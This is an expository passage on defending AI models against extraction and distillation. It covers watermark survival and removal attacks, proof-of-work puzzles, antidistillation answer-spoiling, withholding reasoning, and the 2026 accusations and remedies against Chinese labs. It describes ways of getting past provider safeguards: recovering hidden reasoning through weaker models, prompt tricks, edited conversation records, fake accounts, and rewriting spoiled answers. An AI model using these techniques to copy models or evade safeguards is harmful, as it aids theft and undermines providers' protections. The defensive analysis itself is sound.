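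DAWN's triggers are the thief's own past queries, which the thief could look up in 44 milliseconds or less. If the owner adds a little noise to the triggers, the thief has to compare each incoming picture with the whole collection of past queries. For 100,000 photographs, this can take more than seven seconds per query, which few customers would tolerate.

### Removal attacks built for entangled marks

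Many older removal methods work by finding a part of the network that handles only the watermark, and entanglement is meant to prevent such a part from forming. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, no older method worked against every watermark. They argue that testing with only these methods makes entangled watermarks look safer than they are, so they built an attack aimed at entangled watermarks.

Their thief extracts a surrogate from the API's soft or hard answers, then attacks the surrogate using a small amount of labelled data (5 percent of the training set for CIFAR-10). The table shows results for surrogates extracted with the stronger of two methods. For the crafted class, it counts pictures in either of the two classes that serve as evidence.

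| Watermark and task | Surrogate's accuracy, before and after removal (%) | Triggers that work, before and after removal (%) | Triggers that work in an unmarked model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE, CIFAR-10 | 89.15, 88.51 | 99.65, 5.88 | 17.53 |
| MEA-Defender, CIFAR-10 | 82.15, 81.35 | 99.20, 4.76 | 0.96 |
| Crafted class, CIFAR-10 | 89.29, 88.94 | 94.00, 79.33 | 12.00 |
| Crafted class, CIFAR-20 | 80.64, 80.18 | 85.33, 70.67 | 6.67 |
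| Crafted class, Imagenette | 86.04, 84.35 | 86.67, 76.67 | 11.35 |
| Crafted class, encyclopedia entries | 95.15, 94.83 | 97.33, 88.72 | 15.39 |
| Crafted class, spoken commands | 96.46, 95.96 | 95.00, 82.12 | 8.66 |

The EWE and MEA-Defender watermarks survived extraction almost perfectly, but removal then erased nearly all of both marks and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures commercially costs about $2,400, so the 2,500 labels the thief needed would cost $120. If each point of accuracy were worth $50,000 to the thief (an invented figure), removing EWE would cost about $32,000, almost all of it in lost accuracy. This total is R + A in the inequality for deterrence, and it would be far below most expected penalties.

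However, the best older method did about as well on these surrogates, reducing EWE to 5.31 percent and MEA-Defender to 5.20 percent, though it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points more. The MEA-Defender watermark may also partly survive. With 500 triggers, an unmarked model would match about 5 and the MEA-Defender surrogate about 24. An owner could use that difference as evidence if unmarked models still matched only about 5 after the same removal attack.

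The thief also can't easily tell whether removal has worked. Xiao and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on each watermarked victim model, and EWE's success rate afterwards ranged from 0.86 to 90.99 percent. They could choose the best combination because they had the triggers, but a thief without them would have to guess or accept a larger loss of accuracy to be safe. The most aggressive settings reduced EWE's success rate to about 4 percent or less and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

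The crafted class held up much better. Its lowest result after removal was 64.67 percent, for CIFAR-20 surrogates extracted with the weaker method, although the paper's abstract gives the minimum as 70.15 percent. Counting only the chosen class, survival after removal ranged from 56.00 to 73.45 percent across the five tasks. A thief who went to the trouble of removing the watermark would therefore still be easy to identify.

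Nine older attacks left between 72.67 and 96.67 percent of the watermark in CIFAR-10 surrogates, and five of them removed slightly more of it than Xiao and colleagues' own attack did. Their attack exploits a weakness that they designed the crafted class to avoid, so it is not the hardest test. An attack that another team aimed at the crafted class would give better evidence.

Watermarks can also be removed from language models. Pan and colleagues removed watermarks that student models had inherited, using little computation and with little loss of ability.

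### An early verdict and later results

Inventors had each tested their own watermarks against a few attacks, so Lukas and colleagues surveyed 29 attacks, including some that nobody had tried on watermarks before. They tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In their criterion, a watermark is robust if the owner can choose settings under which no attack succeeds. An attack succeeds if it brings the mark below the detection threshold and leaves a surrogate within five points of the victim's accuracy. Let V(d, a) be the surrogate's accuracy when the owner uses settings d and the thief uses attack a, with V = 0 if the attack fails. The outcome is

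min over d of max over a of V(d, a)

The thief picks the attack that leaves the most accurate unmarked copy, and the owner picks the settings that minimize that copy's accuracy. The watermark is robust only if the result is 0. This standard is demanding because it assumes both sides know the whole table of outcomes, whereas a real thief could not measure the mark.

None of the eleven watermarks met the standard for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a thief could obtain a surrogate model without the watermark and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for EWE and at most two for the others. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did. Some watermarks could be removed with almost no computing, while EWE was among those that took the most.

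Only one attack removed the DAWN watermark on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues designed that attack for DAWN, and it requires several queries for each image, which raises both the thief's API bill and the cost of removal.

The verdict covers several kinds of theft. In some attacks the thief already had the victim's weights, and in the extraction attacks the thief had the full set of training images. Most of the eleven schemes were also published without a statement of whether they were meant to survive extraction. Marks from later designs, such as T2S and the crafted class, have survived extraction in good copies. Xiao and colleagues' results support the older verdict for EWE and MEA-Defender when the thief tries to remove the mark after extraction, but the crafted class is a promising exception.

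### Repeating the test and reporting it

Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the largest deviation from the average. For an older kind of mark that blends a pattern into the whole picture, survival in CIFAR-10 surrogates averaged 39.44 percent but deviated from that average by up to 12.6 points. An owner should check the worst run as well as the average, because a thief needs only one copy without a detectable mark.

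A useful report on the crafted class for CIFAR-10 would give the survival figures along with the thief's resources (5 percent of the training data and 25,000 queries), the accuracy of the victim and the surrogate, and the match rate of unmarked models. It would also state that removing the watermark took 2,500 labelled pictures and lowered accuracy by 0.35 points. Readers need these details to judge whether the thief was realistic and whether the surrogate was worth having.

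### What limits survival

Lukas and colleagues limit the thief to true labels for at most a third of the training data, because someone with more could train a model without stealing one. The dangerous thieves are those with enough data to remove the watermark but too little to train their own model. For EWE on CIFAR-10, 5 percent of the data was enough to remove the watermark, so many potential thieves fall within this range.

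A watermark can also fail to survive extraction if it is too separate from the model's task. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model, in which every answer the surrogate gives is a weighted sum of answers the thief collected. If all the collected answers are multiples of (1, 0) and the watermark's answer is (0, 1), no weighted sum of the collected answers can produce the watermark's answer, so the surrogate cannot learn the watermark.

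They also connect entanglement with resistance to removal. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the model's output for input x, which describes how changing each weight would change that output. For N_w watermark inputs X_w and N ordinary inputs X, they derive

‖φ(X_w) φ(X)ᵀ‖ ≥ N_w × N × RE

where RE is their measure of entanglement. The left side measures how far the same weights control both kinds of answer. Earlier research had linked larger values to greater resistance against older removal methods. The derivation assumes a simple layered network, and the later attack removed EWE despite its high entanglement. Entanglement therefore helps a mark get into the surrogate but cannot guarantee that it stays there.

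Survival also depends on how much accuracy the owner will give up. Jia and colleagues trained many EWE models with different settings and found that, on Fashion MNIST, the most accurate models tended to have much weaker watermarks. On spoken commands, most settings left almost no watermark in the surrogate, but a few gave both a strong watermark and high accuracy, so a careful search of the settings can avoid some of the accuracy loss.

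A watermark's design can matter more for its survival than the accuracy sacrificed for it. On CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender reduced the victim model's accuracy far more than the crafted class did, yet removal erased nearly all of MEA-Defender's watermark.

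## Raising the cost of extraction directly

A watermark helps the owner only after the theft. Other defences act while the thief is still collecting answers. They either raise E, the extraction cost in the deterrence inequality, or make the copy worse.

### A puzzle before every answer

In calibrated proof of work, a customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, give harder puzzles to customers whose queries reveal more about the model. Each exchange has five steps:

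1. The customer sends a batch of queries.
2. The owner estimates how much the answers would reveal and adds this to the customer's running total.
3. The owner sends a puzzle whose difficulty depends on that total.
4. The customer's computer solves the puzzle and returns the solution.
5. The owner checks the solution and releases the answers.

The puzzle is a version of Hashcash, which bitcoin also uses. The owner sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending that gives the whole string a hash starting with k zeros in binary. Hashes look random, so the computer has to try one ending after another. It needs 2ᵏ tries on average, but the owner can check the result by computing a single hash. In Dziedzic and colleagues' measurements, a puzzle with 24 zeros took an average of 23 seconds and one with 30 zeros took 2,832 seconds.

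The owner estimates what an answer reveals using differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much answers disclose about the records behind them. The owner divides the training data among many models (50 for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on each query. If nearly all agree, the answer hardly depends on any particular training example, so it reveals little. If the vote is close, a few examples may have decided it.

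To measure how close the vote was, the owner calculates the chance that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

½ × Σ erfc((n_win − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n_win is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for class i, and σ is the size of the noise. The sum covers the losing classes. The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls rapidly towards 0 as its input grows. With σ = 2, the value used for CIFAR-10, a vote of 48 to 2 gives a chance of practically zero, while a vote of 27 to 23 gives about 8 percent. A higher chance means a higher privacy cost for the query.

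The owner then compares the customer's total privacy cost with that of a typical honest customer after the same number of queries. If the two totals differ by x, the time needed to solve the puzzle should be 1.0075ˣ. The work therefore doubles with every 93 units of difference, and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760.

In slides about the method, Kaleem, Dziedzic and colleagues report that the puzzles increased a legitimate user's querying time from 82 to 100 seconds, a factor of 1.22. For a thief using Knockoff, who queries with pictures from another collection, the time rose from 166 to 8,730 seconds, a factor of 52.6.

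The paper gives different timings for the same kinds of client. These are for CIFAR-10, where the victim model was 95.6 percent accurate:

| Client | Pictures sent | Queries | Time without puzzles (s) | Time with puzzles (s) | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | in-distribution | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7 |
| MixMatch thief | in-distribution | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7 |
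| Knockoff thief | from another collection | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8 |
| Data-free thief | computer-generated | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2 |

The penalty depends heavily on the settings. The paper reports that the data-free thief's time rises about ninefold, but the slides report a 32,000-fold rise, to 4.59 billion seconds, or about 145 years.

### Thieves who query like customers

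The MixMatch thief in the table spends only 24 percent more time and gets the best copy. The owner's estimate depends only on the queries, not on what the thief later does with the answers, and this thief sends random pictures of the kind the model was built to classify, just as Dziedzic and colleagues assume an honest customer does. MixMatch trains a model on unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones, so 8,000 answers and 8,000 more pictures are enough for a good copy. On photographs of house numbers, the same attack produced a copy with 97.2 percent accuracy, compared with 96.2 percent for the victim, and the puzzles lengthened the querying only from 278 to 286 seconds.

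Dziedzic and colleagues reply that thieves may not be able to collect suitable pictures. But the puzzles then add the most expense for thieves who already pay the most for queries. At $1 per thousand queries, the data-free thief pays $20,000 before solving any puzzles, while the MixMatch thief pays $8.

A thief can also try to keep the privacy cost low by choosing pictures that are easy for the model to classify. When Dziedzic and colleagues tried this, the privacy cost fell, but in most cases so did the copy's accuracy, presumably because the copy learns less from easy pictures. The attack by Zhu and colleagues favours public photographs close in meaning to the victim's classes. It might do better, because the voting models would probably agree on those photographs more often than on Knockoff's.

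An honest customer with unusual pictures, such as a wildlife charity that sends blurred photographs taken at night, could run up a high privacy cost and get puzzles as hard as a thief's. Dziedzic and colleagues' figure of less than twice the usual time for a legitimate user doesn't cover such a customer, because their legitimate user draws pictures at random from the kind of data the model was trained on.

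### What cheap computing does to the scheme

The Knockoff thief's 86,185 seconds amount to about 24 hours. If one processor does all the work and rents for 5 cents an hour (an invented but realistic price), the puzzles cost the thief about $1.20. The data-free thief's puzzles would cost about $37. Neither sum would deter a thief who stands to save hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Faster hardware shortens even these solving times. A puzzle with 30 zeros takes about a billion tries, so the 2,832 seconds in Dziedzic and colleagues' test correspond to roughly 380,000 tries a second. They wrote their solver in Python, which is slow for this purpose, and a modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second. An owner could compensate by making the puzzles thousands of times harder, but a customer with an ordinary laptop would then wait for hours. Kaleem and colleagues list setting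 the difficulty independently of hardware as an open problem.

A thief can also split the puzzles among many machines, which removes most of the delay but doesn't reduce the total work. Dziedzic and colleagues mention proof of elapsed time, which makes the customer's processor sit idle for a set period, as a way to save energy. But it needs special hardware, and a thief could leave many processors waiting at once. They also suggest charging more for queries that reveal more, which avoids these problems because faster hardware doesn't lower the price.

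A thief can also reduce the work required by spreading queries over fake accounts. Suppose one account's total is 1,000 units above that of a typical customer, and its next puzzle takes 1,760 times the basic time. If the thief had spread the same queries evenly over ten accounts, each would be 100 units above, and each account's next puzzle would take 2.1 times the basic time, or 21 times for all ten. Anthropic reported in February that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that every account still has to solve its own puzzles, and propose setting the difficulty from each query alone, so that splitting the queries would gain nothing. They left testing this idea to future work.

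Unlike a watermark, proof of work never changes an answer, which is a clear advantage for honest customers. It also doesn't require going to court, testing a suspect model or retraining the victim. But it makes everyone wait, and it leaves no mark in the copy that the owner could detect later. The owner also has to train the voting models, which is practical for fifty small image classifiers but would not be for fifty large language models. The slides outline a version that estimates the privacy cost with a single model.

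### Answers that spoil the copy

An owner can also give the thief answers that make bad training material. Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling for language models in 2025. Like the antidistillation fingerprinting that Xu and colleagues later derived from it, the method uses a proxy model and a strength setting λ, but it scores each token by estimating how much training on that token would increase a student's error on a chosen task, such as mathematics. A larger λ harms the student more, but also moves the teacher further from the words it would normally choose.

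Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method at three strengths on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. At all three strengths, the student performed worse than one trained on normal answers, but the teacher's performance also fell, by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a company would accept even the smallest loss.

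The main finding is that students trained on answers altered at the two lower strengths almost caught up with the normal student after further training with reinforcement learning. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the thief still gained from the theft. Distillation seems to help mainly by widening the range of problems that a student solves at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning rewards those occasional successes and makes them more frequent, and training on slightly altered answers can still produce enough of them for this to work. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, but at that strength there was little reason to copy the teacher.

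Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, leave the reasoning largely correct and change its style. Earlier research had suggested that students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating how a teacher writes. The new method therefore pushes the teacher into one of four awkward styles whenever a separate detector marks a user as malicious:

- Scratchpad produces informal thinking aloud.
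- Distractor starts on an unrelated subject and then returns to the question.
- Dead-end reaches a wrong answer, retracts it and starts again.
- Jargon replaces plain words with obscure technical ones.

To build each style, Ngo and Chattopadhyay had the teacher answer 200 questions twice, once normally and once in the style. They averaged the network's internal activations (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that represents the style. While the teacher writes, the owner replaces the activation x at certain layers with

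x + α × ‖x‖ × v

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. In the experiments, α was between 0.03 and 0.1, so each change was 3 to 10 percent of the activation's length. A keyed hash of details such as the user's name and the time picks the style for each request, which makes the pattern harder for a thief to recognise.

This direct change to the activations is hard to undo with instructions. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay told the steered model to use simple everyday English, it still wrote about the "magnitude of pecuniary remittance". The same instruction easily cancelled a Jargon style they had requested in words.

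Training on a mixture of the four styles lowered the students' accuracy on two math problem sets by roughly 6 to 12 percent. The strongest student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, lost only 6 to 7 percent. Single styles sometimes did much more harm. On GSM8K, Distractor alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32 percent, even though the teacher scored best with that style.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also compared their method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, which fine-tunes the teacher so that its normal output is harder to learn from. All three harmed the students about equally once the researchers had removed broken answers from the training data. The methods differed much more in what they did to the teacher's answers:

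| Method | Answers that repeat themselves endlessly (%) | Answers with no final result (%) | Time to write 20 answers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | not reported | not reported | 200 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 10.40 | 19.48 | 719 |
| DOGe | 4.46 | 4.91 | 1,107 |
| Changed style | 0.50 | 1.03 | 236 |

Antidistillation sampling is slow partly because the proxy model must run for every token. A company could hardly sell a service in which one answer in five lacks a result, so changing the style is much more practical than the other two methods.

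The defense still depends heavily on the detector, because a thief it misses gets unaltered answers. In a simulation, student models performed clearly worse only when at least 75 percent of their training answers were in the altered styles. At 50 percent or below, they did about as well as with normal answers. A thief who spreads queries over many accounts and keeps half of them undetected would therefore escape most of the damage.

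The detector will also flag some honest customers by mistake, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure the effect on them. These customers would presumably get rambling or pompous answers, and sometimes wrong ones, without knowing why. In one example with a stronger setting, the steered model was asked how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. It rounded 50 minutes to 0.83 hours and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

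A watermark affects a wrongly suspected customer less than spoiled answers do, and it leaves evidence in the copy. The argument for spoiled answers is that they waste the thief's money without a lawsuit. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a ban prompts thieves to open a new account, whereas thieves who receive spoiled answers keep paying for data and discover that it is poor only when they train on it.

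However, a thief who notices the odd style can remove it by rewriting the answers. Light paraphrasing with an older program didn't help, but rewriting with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made the answers easy to learn from again. Answers in three of the styles became even better training material after rewriting, apparently because their length gave the rewriter more detail to work with. The defence therefore adds the cost of running a mid-sized model over the stolen text, which is small compared with the cost of training a large student. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also measured their students straight after distillation, so later reinforcement learning might remove some of the remaining damage.

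### Withholding the reasoning

A provider can also withhold a model's reasoning traces. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific statement that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. The two statements describe the same drop, since a tenfold reduction is 90 percent and a hundredfold reduction is 99 percent.

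Claude's API already returned summaries instead of full reasoning traces, but thieves had found ways around this. Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2026 that a thief could take the encrypted reasoning that an API returns with an answer, feed it to a weaker model from the same company, and get that model to write the reasoning out. Javaheri and colleagues used a variant of this attack to obtain full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

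Some of Anthropic's restrictions would block that route. The Chinese financial journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and that only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 also can't edit Claude's side of the conversation record. Thieves had used such edits to repeatedly try to extract the protected text.

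A two-stage classifier then looks for other attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language or to write them between special tags. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, so up to 1,000 in every million honest requests could still be wrongly blocked. If, hypothetically, one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests would be honest.

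Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, including those it blocks by mistake, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits. 许 adds that some developers have had to update their software to work with the new restrictions, and that Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

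Charging for blocked requests adds failed attempts to the cost of extraction. Suppose a request costs 2 cents and one extraction attempt in 100 succeeds (both figures invented). Collecting 100,000 traces would cost the thief $2,000 if blocked requests are free and $200,000 if every attempt is charged. The thief can't use computing power to reduce this bill, as they could to solve a puzzle faster. Opening more accounts doesn't reduce it either, unless the thief pays with stolen cards or free credits.

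The only later enforcement these measures need is closing accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting, but resellers replace them, so the company has to keep detecting new ones. A watermark needs less upkeep once it is in place, and it can still help after a thief has got past the other defences.

Anthropic's figure measures how much data was taken, not the quality of the resulting copies. A thief who used to collect a million traces would still get 10,000 after a hundredfold fall. In the TextSeal experiment, about 2,000 traces clearly improved a small student model's school mathematics. A large model meant to compete with Claude would presumably need far more, but its developer could also choose the remaining traces carefully. The figure can also only cover distillers that Anthropic recognises.

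Anthropic has some evidence that summarising a model's traces reduces the quality of copies trained on them. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. One trained on summarised traces scored 8.6 points lower, at 71.8 percent, but still fixed most of the bugs in the test.

Reinforcement learning may narrow this gap too. Javaheri and colleagues had a small Llama model expand the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into new reasoning traces, then trained students on those traces. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded Claude and GPT summaries did about as well on hard mathematics problems as students trained on the full traces. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics, so the result may not hold for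 large models that write software. To find out what the October restrictions achieve, someone would have to train students on the data thieves can still collect, give them the further training a real competitor would, and compare them with students trained on the data available before the restrictions.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to one answer at a time can work in general, because a mathematician and a thief may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both. They make an exception for narrow subjects. Claude Fable 5 refuses certain cybersecurity questions. This reportedly foiled one attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, but it also denies answers to honest security researchers. For other subjects, they recommend looking for patterns across many related queries while a theft is under way, which is difficult when the thief has spread the queries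 over thousands of accounts.

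## Whether the threat of being caught deters in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting its Claude models. By July, according to the company, two of them were sending Claude far more queries than before. This is consistent with the deterrence inequality, because a thief who is almost certain to get caught will still steal if the penalty is small enough.

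### The accusations and the replies

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories used resellers. They mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and this grading would not have passed on a watermark in Claude's text.

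According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude in a complaint to US senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that the alleged campaign involved 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

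The American government made its own accusations in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, services that hide the user's identity, and the resellers known as transfer stations. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

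The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development work and makes that work much faster and cheaper. They don't quantify either saving in their summary. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. If they are right, E is higher for such a laboratory than its own figures suggest.

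Some details of the accusation are hard to reconcile. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so these two American models could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

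China rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, said that American companies distil models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

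TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly by the time of publication. Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who considers the charge an attempt to hold back a competitor.

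### How investigators identified the copiers

Anthropic relied on account and network evidence in February. It compared internet addresses, examined request metadata, traced the servers involved, and in some cases heard from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the queries attributed to MiniMax matched the company's published product plans.

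Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the same kind of evidence for campaigns by seven laboratories. Anthropic mentions no watermark in either account, so neither is a public example of a watermark in a suspect model being used as evidence. The text watermark Anthropic announced in August could hardly have helped, because it was meant for future models and the campaigns with published dates ran between March and July.

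The agencies' immediate recommendations don't include watermarks either. They advise AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. The changes are meant to make the answers less useful for training, not to make a copied model recognisable.

Account records can show who sent the queries but not what happened to the answers, which a watermark can help show. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but outsiders have little means of checking this. If Claude's text had carried a watermark, someone with the key could have looked for traces of it in Qwen's text, and run the more sensitive tests on any version whose weights were public.

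A watermark would also help when several laboratories use the same reseller. Some of the accounts that sent Alibaba's queries also sent requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator could easily attribute one company's queries to another. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A laboratory that only bought transcripts would leave no queries in the model owner's records, but its model could inherit the watermark.

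But the September findings also show a new way to misread a positive test. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. An owner who tested such a service through its API might find a very strong watermark simply because the text came from the owner's model. The test would have caught unauthorised resale, but it wouldn't show how the company trained its own model. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem. Where the weights aren't public, an unusually strong mark should make the owner suspect a relay, since student models normally inherit a weaker one.

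### What an owner could do with a positive test

If an owner tests a rival's model correctly and gets a p-value of one in a million, that is very good evidence that the model learned from the owner's outputs, but every legal remedy requires something more.

The most direct claim is breach of contract. The Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms of use or licence, and Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. The watermark would support the claim that somebody used the outputs for training, but the owner would need account records to show that the defendant had accepted the terms. A laboratory that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have had a contract with the owner. The owner must also put a value on the loss, which is difficult when the defendant paid for the outputs.

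Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating corporate law, but the passage it quotes from the company mentions only terms of service and regional access restrictions. A breach of those is normally a private dispute, which the owner can take to a local court if the other company is domestic. To enforce a claim against a Chinese laboratory, the owner would have to find assets outside China or persuade a Chinese court to act.

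Copyright looks less promising. American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answers may have no protection, and the terms of service often assign any rights to the customer who asked the question. A watermark doesn't resolve either problem. It also shows only that the student model learned certain word preferences, not that it reproduces protected text. The owner might have a better claim if its own prompts, documentation or software ended up in the copy, but it would need to find them there. One advantage of copyright is that it applies in most countries, including China, even if the defendant never signed anything.

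A model's hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for trade secret protection than its visible answers, which are hard to call secret when any customer can buy them. Providers encrypt or summarise the reasoning, and the laboratories worked to get around those measures. Anthropic describes one test in which a laboratory tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, then built a larger attack from the few that worked. American law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, so a laboratory's use of false identities would matter a great deal.

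An owner could prepare for such a case by marking the hidden reasoning and the visible answers with different keys. Finding the reasoning mark in the student would suggest that it had learned from text the owner never sold. The owner would still have to prove how the defendant got the text, and a defendant abroad would be just as hard to reach.

Resellers who use stolen cards and stolen API keys may be committing fraud whether or not anyone trains a model. A watermark in a surrogate adds almost nothing to a fraud case, which depends on payment and account records. The defendants may also be in several countries, as they were in Microsoft's 2024 suit.

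### Trade measures

A government can impose losses that a private owner can't. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. A laboratory on the list could lose access to chips, software and partners. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies as national security risks. That article and Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) both report that the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

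The committee's decision came before the February accusations, so it wasn't a response to them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the list over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy against it.

Two proposals in Congress would restrict sales of Chinese models to the federal government. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop the government from buying or using them, including inside other companies' software. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense. It covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, as well as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which are not among the six companies named in the September advisory. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote.

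The defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from the restricted ones, including by distillation. A watermark that survives distillation might help enforce that rule by showing that an American product was derived from a banned model. But the Chinese developer would have needed to watermark the model and share the key, or investigators would have needed to mark the model's outputs before they reached the suspect.

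A US licence requirement that took effect on November 19 is intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

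This is a serious burden, but it does little to deter extraction. A penalty deters an act only if people can avoid the penalty by not committing the act, and this rule restricts Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anyone's model. It might even encourage extraction, since a shortage of chips raises B. But training a student also takes chips, so Anthropic argues that chip controls limit extraction as well.

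### Whether naming a company deters it

So far, getting caught has mainly led to publicity and lost accounts, with little formal punishment. Anthropic's counts for the three laboratories it named in February suggest that these consequences did not stop them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges or conduct reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
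| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count, but its own reseller, run through a shell company |

DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July were about 80 times its February total. Alibaba's figures also rose after an accusation. Anthropic told senators of nearly 29 million exchanges, then in September counted over 151 million between May and July, at least 122 million of which were not in the earlier count. Either the campaign grew sharply after June, or Anthropic had at first seen only part of it.

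Better detection may explain some of the increase for the other companies too. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's later exchanges were customers' requests that the companies passed on to Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it relayed, but it is unclear how many became training data. No one knows how many queries the laboratories would have sent if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't check its counts. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent.

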